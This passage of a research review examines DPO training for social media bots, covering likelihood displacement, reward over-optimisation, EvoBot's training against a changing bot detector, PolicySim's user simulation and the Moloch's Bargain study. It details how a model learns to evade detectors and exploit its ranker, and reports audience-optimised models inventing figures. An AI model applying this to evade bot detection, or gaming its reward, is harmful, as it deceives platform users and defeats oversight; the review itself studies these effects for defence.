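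How much displacement matters in practice is less clear. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that some of it is unavoidable, because SFT has usually just raised the probability of the preferred outputs, and moving the model in any new direction will tend to lower it. In their experiments, output quality first rose as the preferred outputs became less likely, and fell only later. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier findings that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that few answers to such problems are correct. Many different posts can be acceptable for the same user, so displacement is probably less harmful for social bots, unless it changes the opinion a post expresses.

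The margin alone doesn't show any of this. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, in experiments on models that handle both images and text, plain DPO gave a reward of about +2 for the preferred output and −25 for the rejected one, so almost all the margin came from lowering the rejected output's reward. Modified methods reached nearly the same margin while keeping the preferred output more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found displacement on test data, so it isn't just a result of memorising the training pairs.

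### Remedies

One remedy is to filter the pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5 per cent of pairs whose two outputs had the least similar internal representations, refusals increased instead of falling. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for keeping the preferred output likely, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

More recent tests show the limits of an SFT term. *ECHO* reports that it delayed the drift behind vocabulary collapse but did not eliminate it. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small Qwen model on questions about company filings, using a loss that included an SFT term. The preferred outputs stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96 per cent of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy at sorting questions into five categories still fell by 30 percentage points,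 while accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed. The preference pairs had covered neither task. Yuan did not run the experiment without the SFT term and doesn't say what caused the drop, but the result shows that a model can lose other abilities even when the preferred outputs stay about as likely as before.

Other remedies change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in the derivation of DPO. The DPO loss also follows from a weaker goal, which penalises moving away from the reference model only on the outputs in the training pairs. Under mild assumptions, the best model for that goal gives each of those outputs at most 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its original probability. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, in effect raises β for an output as it becomes less likely, which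 resists further decline.

They trained Llama 3 to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with the original model's summaries:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the collapse, but it hardly improved on the original model, and stopping DPO after one pass worked just as well. Under DPO, 99.6 per cent of the preferred outputs that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO.

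*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) addresses squeezing by pushing down rejected outputs less strongly once they are already improbable, and reports that preferred outputs become more likely across several models and datasets. It keeps some of this push because learning the preference depends on it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that learning from rejected outputs may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

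A controlled comparison is a reason to be cautious about all such claims. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with plain DPO and 19 variants of it, some of them designed to keep preferred outputs likely. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than plain DPO. The test did not include SquaredPO or the gated method, and results on mathematics may not carry over to posts. The rankings also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst variant at 1.5 billion parameters but the best of the five offline methods tested at 7 billion. SFT on correct solutions scored 54 per cent against DPO's 49 per cent at the smaller size, but 76 per cent against DPO's 84 per cent at the larger.

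### Who or what ranks the pairs

Nothing in the DPO loss refers to people, platforms or good writing. All the information about what "better" means comes from the labels, so two developers could start with the same model and the same candidate posts, label the pairs differently and end up with very different bots. Researchers have used three kinds of ranker to train models that write social media posts:

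| Ranker | How it produces a pair | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A detector | It scores several posts by the model; the one it rates most human is preferred and the least human is rejected | Text that the detector takes for human |
| The record of what a user did | The user's real post or action is preferred, and a different one generated by a model is rejected | Similarity to that user's behaviour |
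| An audience | Readers, or models standing in for them, choose between posts | Approval |

EvoBot ranks posts using a detector, while PolicySim uses the record of what the user actually posted. These rankings can easily differ. If the nurse really posted "train late", that post ranks above a joke about the railway company when the record is used, but an audience would probably prefer the joke. A detector might rank either one higher, depending on what it has learned to associate with bots.

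### Learning the ranker's blind spots

Each ranker is a measurable proxy for what the developer wants. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In training, this is called over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps improving while real quality stalls or declines.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in the older, two-step method. Because human judgements are expensive, they had one reward model play the part of the human raters and trained a second on its verdicts. They then optimised outputs against the second model and tracked the scores from the first. The resulting curve for reinforcement learning has the form

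R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where R is the true quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality rises until d reaches e^(a/b − 1) and then falls.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the same curve fits DPO well, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Quality generally rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference. With a low β, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Larger models were less prone to this. With DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly was a good indicator of summary quality, so a developer who watches only those numbers can miss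 the decline.

Part of the reason is that the pairs cover a tiny fraction of what a model could write. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible outputs. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second, and nobody has ranked the third. A model that splits its probability equally between the first two minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that always writes the third. A real vocabulary allows vastly more unranked outputs, and their probabilities depend on how the model generalises from the few ranked ones it has seen.

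The errors a bot makes after too much training should therefore depend on who or what ranked the posts. A record of a user's behaviour shows one thing the person did but not the alternatives they might as easily have chosen, so the model may learn to avoid plausible posts. Audiences can reward features that have little to do with quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues discuss earlier research which found that DPO exaggerates raters' preference for longer answers, and they add that smaller and more tightly constrained models relied most on length. None of these rankings necessarily reflects whether a post is true.

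When a detector ranks the model's posts, the model learns to avoid whatever that detector associates with bots. If the detector relies on emojis and links, the model can get a better score by changing those, even as its opinions and choice of topics drift away from those of real users. A high score from the detector used in training is therefore weak evidence that the posts have become more human. A detector that works differently and was not used in training is a fairer test, because the model could not have learned its particular weaknesses.

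## What happens when a bot detector supplies the preferences?

A bot trained against a fixed detector may learn little except how to exploit that detector's weaknesses. Kong and colleagues, who presented EvoBot at the EMNLP conference on natural language processing in November 2025, therefore retrained the detector in each round on the bot's recent posts, so later versions of the bot had to evade a detector trained on posts from earlier versions.

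### Twelve communities with uncertain labels

The accounts came from a dataset that Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) describe in *TwiBot-22*. The researchers started from the Twitter account of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and followed its follow relationships outwards, deliberately choosing varied accounts, until they had a million users and 88 million tweets. Their labels mark 139,943 of these users as bots. The dataset appeared before ChatGPT, so few if any of its bots can have used a modern chat model.

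Experts judged only 1,000 of the accounts. Eight hand-written rules and seven trained models made rough judgements of the rest, which other software combined into labels. These labels matched the experts' on 90.5 per cent of the accounts set aside for checking. This is a good rate for such data, but bots are rare enough for the errors to matter. If 14 per cent of accounts were labelled as bots, and the wrong labels were split evenly between people marked as bots and bots marked as people, a perfect detector would get an F1 of only about 0.66 against these labels. Some of the labelling models also had the same general design as EvoBot's detector, so the detector's agreement with the labels could partly reflect shared errors.

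Kong and colleagues identified 12 communities, containing 40,280 accounts, with an algorithm that finds densely connected groups. Seven communities tweet in English, and the others in Indonesian, Turkish, Arabic, Japanese, or a mixture of Italian and English. About 13 per cent of the accounts have a bot label, ranging from 9 per cent in several communities to 30 per cent in the smallest.

### Four rounds against a changing detector

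EvoBot starts as Llama 2, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023. Supervised fine-tuning on tweets from human accounts turns it into version 0. The researchers first removed links, incomplete sentences and excessive emojis from these tweets.

The detector scores whole accounts, not single posts. Its inputs are the account's tweets, its profile, figures such as its age and number of followers, and its place in the network of who follows whom. It combines each account's data with that of its neighbours, much as an earlier detector, BotRGCN, does, and outputs the probability that the account belongs to a person.

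Each of the four rounds then has the same steps:

1. The researchers sample accounts labelled as bots. EvoBot writes alternative sets of tweets for each one, based on summaries of the account and its neighbours.
2. The detector scores each set as if the account had posted it, with everything else about the account unchanged. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sets form the preference pair.
3. The same version of EvoBot rewrites the tweets of every account labelled as a bot, and a new classifier trains on the altered dataset. The updated detector averages this classifier's scores with those of all the earlier ones.
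4. DPO trains the next version of EvoBot on the preference pairs, with the previous version as the reference model.

Using a bot detector to supply the preferences resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network learns to produce samples that a discriminator network can't tell from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradients, which show how a small change to a sample would make it look more real. Pixel values can be changed slightly, but a word can only be replaced with another word. The GAN that Kong and colleagues built for comparison therefore produced lists of numbers like those a language model uses to represent tweets, but these did not decode into coherent language.

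EvoBot avoids the problem because its detector only has to rank finished text. The researchers could have used the detector's score as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they expected that to be inefficient and unstable. Ranking discards some information, since a pair scored 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same label as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1.

### Harder to detect, but by how much?

The paper calls humans the positive class, but its F1 scores must be for bots. The original detector classified 82.7 per cent of accounts correctly. Even if every error were a human classified as a bot, its F1 for humans would be about 0.89, but the paper reports 0.424.

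Kong and colleagues tested every version of the bot against every version of the detector and averaged the results over the communities. Mean F1 across the detectors fell from 0.770 for the bot with SFT alone to 0.452 for the bot after four rounds. When they tested each detector on the bot from its own round, F1 fell from 0.851 to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550, so the last round made almost no difference. Each detector had trained only on earlier versions of the bot, so the text in these tests was new to it.

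They also compared the final EvoBot with other sources of posts. The table gives F1 scores for the original detector and for a second detector, which combines neighbours' data differently and had no role in EvoBot's training. A lower score means the bots were harder to catch.

| Source of the bot accounts' posts | Original detector | Detector not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts' own tweets | 0.455 | 0.424 |
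| GAN | 0.584 | 0.515 |
| Llama 2, prompted | 0.497 | 0.474 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.458 | 0.407 |
| EvoBot with a single, larger round | 0.454 | 0.440 |
| EvoBot without SFT | 0.449 | 0.440 |
| EvoBot | 0.393 | 0.355 |

EvoBot keeps its advantage in the right-hand column, which is the fairer test, so it learned something more general than how to fool one detector. But both detectors were trained on the same labelled accounts and could share any errors that come from that data.

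SFT and repeated rounds seem to help mainly in combination. With either one removed, EvoBot did no better against the unfamiliar detector than GPT-4o-mini, which had no special training. Against the original detector, the full EvoBot differed from the two reduced versions by about 0.06, only slightly more than the standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05.

The two experiments are hard to reconcile. The original detector scored 0.851 against EvoBot after SFT but only 0.497 against unmodified Llama 2, which would presumably be easier to catch. In both experiments the full training made the bot harder to detect, but F1 fell by 0.32 in one and by 0.10 from plain Llama 2 in the other.

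All of these tests changed only the tweets and kept each account's followers, profile and creation date. The results therefore apply to new text in established accounts, and they don't show whether a complete bot with a newly opened account would go unnoticed on a live platform. A repeat with the newer Llama 3 gave similar trends, but both models are small and long out of date.

### Would the bot end up writing like a human?

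Kong and colleagues argue, with a theorem, that under certain assumptions the contest between bot and detector has its optimum when the bot's posts have exactly the same distribution as human ones.

Let π_H(y | x) be the probability that a human with profile x writes post y, and π(y | x) the probability that the bot does. If the detector sees equal numbers of human and bot posts, the best possible detector gives each post this chance of being human:

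F*(x, y) = π_H(y | x) / (π_H(y | x) + π(y | x))

If people write a certain post with probability 0.03 and the bot writes it with probability 0.01, the detector should assign a probability of 0.75 that a person wrote it. If the two probabilities are equal for every post, it should assign 0.5 every time.

In the theorem, the bot tries to minimise

average of (1 − log F) over its own posts + β · KL(π_H ‖ π)

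The first term is smallest when the bot writes as people do, which means that the ratio u = π / π_H is 1 for every post. Apart from the constant 1, the term equals the average of u · log(1 + u) over human posts. This function curves upwards and the average of u is always 1, so any variation in u raises the term. The published proof switches from 1 − log F to log(1 − F) partway through, but both versions have the same optimum.

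The penalty, KL(π_H ‖ π), is also zero only when the bot matches human behaviour, so it would lead to the same optimum without a detector. Minimising it is the same as minimising the SFT loss on unlimited human data. The DPO stage instead penalises distance from the previous version of the bot, which might not write like a person.

In the earlier example with three possible posts, post C had a probability of 0.10 and a reward of 1. With β at 1, one round of ideal training raises C's probability to 0.23. Four rounds with an unchanged detector, each starting from the last result, raise it to 0.86, however rarely people write C. Retraining the detector should counteract this, because once C is more common among bots than among people, a new classifier can learn to treat it as evidence of a bot. Averaging that classifier with all the older ones slows this correction.

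The theorem also assumes that the bot receives the same mix of profiles as the human population, but in the experiment the profiles for DPO came from accounts labelled as bots. Suppose one type of profile describes 10 per cent of humans and 40 per cent of bots. Even if the bot wrote exactly what people with that profile would write, an ideal detector would put the chance of a human at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2, from the profile alone. Human-like posts would still be the bot's best choice for profiles found in both groups, but for profiles found only among bots, there are no human posts to show what it should write.

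So the theorem describes a related, idealised contest, and the fact that F1 levelled off at 0.55 doesn't show that EvoBot reached its optimum. If the posts had become indistinguishable from human ones and the detector had no other information, it would maximise F1 by flagging every account, which scores about 0.23 when 13 per cent are bots. Account data should raise that figure somewhat. On the original dataset, a detector that ignored tweets scored 0.350. The gap between that and 0.55 suggests that the final posts still differed detectably from human ones, although the two scores come from different tests.

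### Fewer hashtags, but still too many words

The style of the posts is more direct evidence that EvoBot had not reached the human distribution. Kong and colleagues measured each version's average length and the percentage of its posts that contained emojis, hashtags or mentions of other users:

| | Llama 2 | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
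| Characters per post | 238 | 252 | 244 | 240 | 160 | 176 | 94 |
| Emojis | 52.2% | 14.1% | 18.4% | 16.8% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| Hashtags | 69.5% | 30.3% | 12.4% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 14.9% | 18.6% |
| Mentions | 15.0% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 10.8% |

The paper's figures show that posts became slightly longer after SFT, although its text says SFT reduced their length dramatically. Posts became much shorter only in the third round, and even then they were nearly twice as long as human tweets. This is surprising because SFT largely corrected the length of replies in Schwager and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that removing incomplete sentences from the training data also removed many of the shortest tweets.

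SFT sharply reduced emojis and hashtags, though part of that drop must come from removing excessive emojis from the training data. After SFT, the rates rose and fell without settling at human levels. Mentions of other users started above the human rate and ended about as far below it.

In one example from the paper, an account's original posts were short headlines about health, such as "Can Your Brain Ever Get Full?" For the same account, the final EvoBot wrote 63 words about probiotics in pregnancy, which is too long for a standard tweet, and included a warning about confounding variables.

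Preference optimisation carries a known risk of making a model's vocabulary less varied, but EvoBot's vocabulary did not collapse. The share of distinct words among all words it wrote rose from 0.184 after SFT to 0.210 after the fourth round, and the share of distinct three-word sequences rose from 0.929 to 0.945. Shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words, however, so the reduction in length may explain some of the increase.

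EvoBot's posts were also closer in meaning than Llama 2's to what the particular user had posted. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, EvoBot scored 0.562 and Llama 2 scored 0.315. This advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt asked for a reaction to a news event instead, with scores of 0.285 for EvoBot and 0.251 for Llama 2.

The only test with human readers is in the appendix. Five people labelled 300 tweets, 100 from each of three sources, as human or bot. The final detector classified the same tweets.

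| Source | People said "human" | Detector said "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 72.7% | 87.0% |
| EvoBot | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Llama 2 | 48.1% | 51.8% |

With equal numbers of EvoBot and human tweets, these rates give an accuracy of 55 per cent for people and 61 per cent for the detector. People did little better than guessing, partly because they mistook more than a quarter of the human tweets for bot tweets.

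The detector's scores correlated with the share of people who said "human" (r = 0.78), and Kong and colleagues conclude that the detector can stand in for human judges. However, the correlation covers all three sources, so much of it could come from the detector and people agreeing that Llama 2 sounds artificial. During training, the detector must choose the more human of two outputs by the same bot, which is harder, and the test doesn't show whether people would make the same choices.

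The researchers also argue that superficial changes can't explain EvoBot's success. When they removed emojis, hashtags or mentions from the text, the final detector's F1 fell by no more than 0.006. But they removed only one at a time and did not test the effect of length, which changed a great deal during training.

### What the detector gained

For defenders, the useful product of this contest is the detector. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that text like EvoBot's could serve disinformation, but they report that the final detector was also better at finding the original bots. F1 rose from 0.424 to 0.561 and accuracy from 82.7 to 89.2 per cent. Labelling every account human would give an average accuracy of about 85 per cent across the 12 communities, which is better than the original detector but worse than the final one.

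The size of the gain in F1 is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper reports the same accuracy for the original detector but an F1 of 0.455 instead of 0.424. In that comparison, 0.424 is the score of the other detector design, so one table may contain a copying error. A baseline described as random labelling has an accuracy of 22.4 per cent, although random choices between two labels should be right about half the time. For comparison, Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.575 for BotRGCN on the full TwiBot-22 dataset, where it had the highest accuracy of the 35 detectors they tested.

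Keeping the older classifiers and averaging them with the newest gave an F1 of 0.561, compared with 0.457 for the newest alone. A detector trained only on the latest bot seems to lose useful information about earlier ones. Information about the network also helped, since F1 fell to 0.432 without it. This is encouraging for defence, because an operator can change what an account posts much more easily than who follows it.

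The improvement carried over only weakly to unfamiliar accounts. When the researchers trained a detector on one community and tested it on all 12, average F1 rose from 0.314 to 0.359. They also tried the detectors on two older Twitter datasets, Cresci-15 and TwiBot-20. The table compares the accuracy they report with two reference points from the data of Feng and colleagues:

| | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 |
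|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 37.1% | 49.8% |
| Final detector | 43.7% | 52.5% |
| Calling every account a bot | 63.2% | 55.7% |
| BotRGCN, trained on the same dataset | 96.5% | 85.8% |

The detector's F1 rose from 0.148 to 0.285 on Cresci-15 and from 0.237 to 0.343 on TwiBot-20. If the test sets had the same mix of accounts as the full datasets, the final detector caught only about a fifth of the bots in each, and labelling every account a bot would have been more accurate. BotRGCN's scores show that this kind of detector can do well when it has seen similar accounts, so the problem is transferring from one dataset to another. For example, Cresci-15 contains an average of 58 tweets per bot, compared with about 1,350 per human, so training against a language model that posts a lot prepares a detector poorly for these bots.

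Imitated posts can be better training material when the target is another language model. Trokhymovych and colleagues prompted language models to imitate Reddit and Telegram users, trained detectors on the results, and tested them on the ChatGPT accounts that Yang and Menczer had found on Twitter. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.72 for single posts and 0.989 for whole accounts. Those accounts were unusually easy to detect because they had revealed themselves as bots. The researchers did not test fine-tuned bots, but they suggest adding text from fine-tuned models to the training data, which is close to what EvoBot's detector was trained on.

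### Simulated reactions to Covid, Ukraine and the Super Bowl

Kong and colleagues also tested whether a population of EvoBots reacts to news the way a real community does. The bots replaced human users in a simulated network. Each bot saw a news item and recent tweets from the accounts it followed, then wrote a post. One simulation covered the Covid-19 pandemic, with one event a month from January 2020 to March 2022. The other covered the start of the full-scale war in Ukraine, with one event a day for 18 days.

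A separate program scored the sentiment of every post from −1 to +1, and the researchers treated this score as the user's opinion. It is a rough substitute, since two people can be equally angry about a war and support opposite sides. At each step they compared the simulated and real averages and standard deviations, which measure how much opinions vary. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

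| Model | Covid: average | Covid: variation | Ukraine: average | Ukraine: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.104 | 0.554 |
| Lorenz | 0.107 | 0.264 | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| Llama 2 | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.202 | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.135 | 0.238 |
| EvoBot | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.101 | 0.194 |

Bounded confidence and Lorenz are older models that represent opinions as numbers, without any language. In the bounded confidence model, a user moves towards another user's opinion only if their opinions are already close. The Lorenz model adds psychological effects such as a bias towards similar views.

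EvoBot had the smallest error in every column, and repeating the simulations three times gave similar results. Its leads over GPT-4o-mini on average Covid sentiment and over bounded confidence on average Ukraine sentiment were not statistically significant. The clearest gain was in variety of opinion, where language models tend to be too uniform. EvoBot's sentiment about Ukraine still varied less than that of real users, with a standard deviation of 0.480 compared with 0.670.

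Averages over a whole simulation can be more accurate than the individual steps. EvoBot's mean sentiment about Ukraine was −0.237, almost exactly the real −0.239, because days that were too positive cancelled out days that were too negative. On a typical day, it was off by 0.101.

The paper's dates are also inconsistent. According to the main text, the Ukraine simulation starts on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion. But the list of events in the appendix puts the invasion on 13 February and dates every later event from there. If the researchers used those dates to match the simulation with real tweets, they compared simulated reactions to the invasion with tweets posted 11 days before it.

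The last simulation modelled how news spreads in a community of baseball fans. The researchers gave the news that the Los Angeles Rams had won the 2022 Super Bowl to the first 30 users who had posted about it in reality. Everyone else could learn of it only from accounts they followed. Over the next three weeks, the number of EvoBots discussing the game grew quickly and then levelled off, as it had among the real users, and it stayed closer to the real curve than the number of Llama 2 bots did. The paper gives no error figure for this comparison, which leaves out GPT-4o-mini. Kong and colleagues attribute EvoBot's result to its shorter, more direct posts. They attribute the remaining mismatch, which was largest in the first days, to real fans having many other ways to hear the score.

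## What happens when users' behaviour or an audience's approval supplies the preferences?

A detector's score indicates how human a post looks. For researchers who want to simulate a platform's users, it matters more whether a particular person would have written the post. The score doesn't show this, but a record of what those users did can help predict it. PolicySim, which Huang and colleagues presented at the Web Conference in April 2026, takes its preferences from such a record.

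PolicySim is designed to test platform policies on a simulated version of X or of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, before they affect real users. Platforms usually try out a change, such as a new recommendation algorithm, on some of their users and compare them with the rest. If the change spreads misinformation or sets people against one another, it harms real people.

### The user's own post always wins

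The simulated users were modelled on 924 human accounts from the political part of TwiBot-20, a Twitter dataset from 2020. A language model summarised each account's likely identity, interests, writing style and habits of interaction. SFT trained a small Qwen model to predict whether the user would post, repost or do something else in response to an event, and to produce the text. DPO then trained it to favour the user's real response over attempts by the original Qwen model that were unlike it.

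The table shows what each stage contributed. Text similarity is BERTScore F1, which uses a language model's numerical representations of words to match those in the generated post with the closest ones in the real post. For the last column, another language model judged whether each agent was suitable to act as a social media user.

| Version | Text similarity | Correct actions | Judged suitable |
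|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 48.3 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| SFT only | 52.7 | 54.4% | 44.8% |
| DPO only | 48.0 | 53.9% | 61.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.1 | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| PolicySim without user summaries | 45.2 | 58.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3, untrained | 46.3 | 52.4% | 71.9% |

SFT alone made the text more like the real posts but made the choice of action less accurate. DPO alone improved neither, and only the combination improved both. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model must learn the structure and style of posts from examples before DPO can help, which agrees with the theory. The user summaries mattered at least as much as the training. Without the summaries, text similarity fell below that of the untrained model.

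All these differences are uncertain. The standard deviations are 13 to 16 points for text similarity and 20 to 30 points for actions. If they describe variation between the five runs that the paper averages, the 5-point gain in correct actions is only a third of its standard error, and the 10-point gain in text similarity is about equal to its standard error. They may instead describe variation between users, and then the averages could be more reliable.

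The judge, however, favoured Llama 3 without further training over every version of PolicySim. Its verdicts also became less favourable after SFT, even though SFT had brought the text closer to real posts. (The paper describes suitability as a rating from 0 to 100, but the judge was instructed to answer yes or no, and the published standard deviations fit a percentage of yes answers.) Huang and colleagues suggest that Llama's earlier training made its responses more socially appropriate. If so, the judge was favouring polite responses, even though real users aren't always polite.

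The evidence for Weibo comes from the same kind of judge, which approved the Twitter-trained model 69.9 per cent of the time there, compared with 52.1 per cent for the untrained one. The trained model's approval rate was lower on Twitter, where it was trained, at 59.4 per cent. These scores don't show whether the trained model's posts resembled real Weibo posts.

Using real posts as the winners also has a less obvious effect. Suppose every preferred post comes from a person and every rejected one from the untrained model. The reward that best explains such pairs is

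r(x, y) = log(π_H(y | x) / π_0(y | x))

where π_H is the probability that the user writes post y and π_0 is the probability that the untrained model does. The highest rewards go to posts that people write much more often than the untrained model does, which may not be the posts that people write most often.

In an invented example, people reply in one line 60 per cent of the time, the untrained model does so 20 per cent of the time, and SFT has raised the model's rate to the correct 60 per cent. With β at 1, ideal DPO training then multiplies the probability of one-line replies by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and that of longer replies by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. After rescaling, the model writes one-line replies 90 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, and PolicySim's selection of dissimilar outputs changes the reward somewhat, but a model can still rank the real post first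 in every pair and exaggerate its author's habits.

### Do accurate users make an accurate society?

Huang and colleagues also examined the simulation as a whole. They gave the agents ten news items about abortion from 2022, after the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, and tracked support for anti-abortion legislation on a scale from −1 to +1. Average support fell quickly and then gradually rose. They treat this as validation because it matches the trend they expected, but they give no polling data for comparison, and the tweets the agents are based on are two years older than the events.

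Next, an algorithm adjusted the recommendations by trial and error to encourage exchanges between users who disagreed without provoking abuse. The share of interactions between opposing sides rose from 4 to 56 per cent, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.056 to 0.039. Average support for anti-abortion legislation also moved from 0.01 to 0.38, although this was not a goal. A platform would need to know whether the policy would shift real users' opinions this far or whether the shift is a quirk of the simulated users, and comparing individual simulated posts with real ones can't answer that question.

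One reason is that small errors in individual behaviour can cause large errors in the behaviour of the group. Suppose every user has nine followers, and each follower has a 10 per cent chance of reposting a message. Each copy leads to 0.9 further copies on average, so the message appears 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times. If the simulated users repost 11 per cent of the time instead, each copy leads to 0.99 more, and the total is 100. An error of one percentage point, which a test of individual actions could easily miss, makes the message appear ten times as often.

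The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tested a version of Meta's Llama 4 in games where connected players can cooperate or put themselves first. The model reproduced the overall course of cooperation in human groups, but not the full variety among individuals or the way people's choices depend on circumstances. The paper concludes that group-level agreement may be enough to forecast a similar group's behaviour, but not to understand how people would respond to an intervention. PolicySim is meant for the second use.

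Larooij and Törnberg found in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) that many simulations are judged only by whether their agents seem believable. They recommend judging a simulation by its operational validity, meaning whether its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) also calls for evidence about the agents, the mechanisms and the overall outcomes. It describes one platform, AgentSociety, that researchers compared with large social surveys.

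According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), earlier platform simulations have either reproduced known social patterns or matched how real users' attitudes changed over time. EvoBot's simulations matched changes in users' average sentiment. PolicySim is meant to compare policies, so a more relevant test would be to simulate a change that a platform has already made and check the result against the measured effect.

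Better imitation may not be enough to pass such a test. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can improve how an agent describes its motives without making it act on them when incentives change. A new policy also puts the agents in a situation missing from their training data. Li and Tao also criticise simulations that consist only of agents exchanging messages, but PolicySim does better here because it models what the platform shows to each agent.

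Results can also depend on details that researchers rarely check. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users with fixed opinions on regulating AI. When each user saw ten recommended posts instead of five, the share of interactions between like-minded users rose from 54.2 to 56.8 per cent. When like-minded users were slightly less connected at the start, the share was 46.2 per cent, so most interactions were between users with opposing views. Real networks also vary in how connected like-minded users are, so this sensitivity may be realistic, but it means that a simulation's network needs to match the real one. PolicySim's sample of Twitter has only 302 follow links for its 924 accounts.

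Sensitivity to a prompt's formatting is harder to excuse. In a repeated game between two agents, Ye and colleagues described the same strategic persona either in plain prose or as a bulleted list. The list lowered the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, while the format changed the rate by about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about policy need the strictest checks of this kind, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions.

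### Training on the post that readers prefer

Someone who runs an account for profit or influence would rather have a post that more people like than one that reproduces what an ordinary user wrote. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win an audience's approval in sales, elections and social media. In the social media task, a model reads a news article and writes two posts about it, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini then plays 20 readers with different personas, who each choose which post to like. The personas come from a collection of character profiles that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

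The researchers use rejection fine-tuning, not DPO. They fine-tune the model with SFT only on the post that most readers chose, so training doesn't directly lower the probability of the other post or keep the model close to a reference model.

Choosing winners still changes what the model writes. Suppose 20 per cent of its posts are sensational, and a sensational post beats a plain one 70 per cent of the time. Both posts in a pair are sensational in 4 per cent of cases and exactly one is in 32 per cent, so sensational posts make up 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 26.4 per cent of the winners. SFT moves the model towards that rate. If the readers' tastes stayed the same, four rounds would take it to about 53 per cent. (El and Zou ran one round.)

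The paper also tests a variant called text feedback, in which the model must also predict the readers' comments on both posts. The paper's headline figures for social media come from this variant. The table gives the trained model's win rate against its untrained version and the share of posts that the paper classes as disinformation. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Model and method | Win rate | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
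|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen3, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama 3.1, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama 3.1, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

With text feedback, Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 points, but its disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Llama also became more popular, but its disinformation fell. The results are therefore inconsistent on whether becoming more popular makes a model less accurate.

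"Disinformation" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. GPT-4o checked whether a post contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the article. This check misses false statements without numbers, and it can flag a true figure that the model happened to know. In one example, an article about a bombing in Pakistan reports at least 78 deaths. The untrained model gave no figure, the model with rejection fine-tuning gave 78, and the one with text feedback gave 80. The simulated readers saw only the posts, so they could not have known which figure was right.

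Choosing winners can't fully explain Qwen's increase. With two candidates per article, selection can at most double a feature's frequency, and only if every post with that feature wins. That would take Qwen from 1.66 per cent to about 3.3 per cent, but plain rejection fine-tuning reached 3.97 per cent. The difference is only about seven posts and could be chance. Qwen may also have learned a more general habit, such as including more figures, and got some of them wrong.

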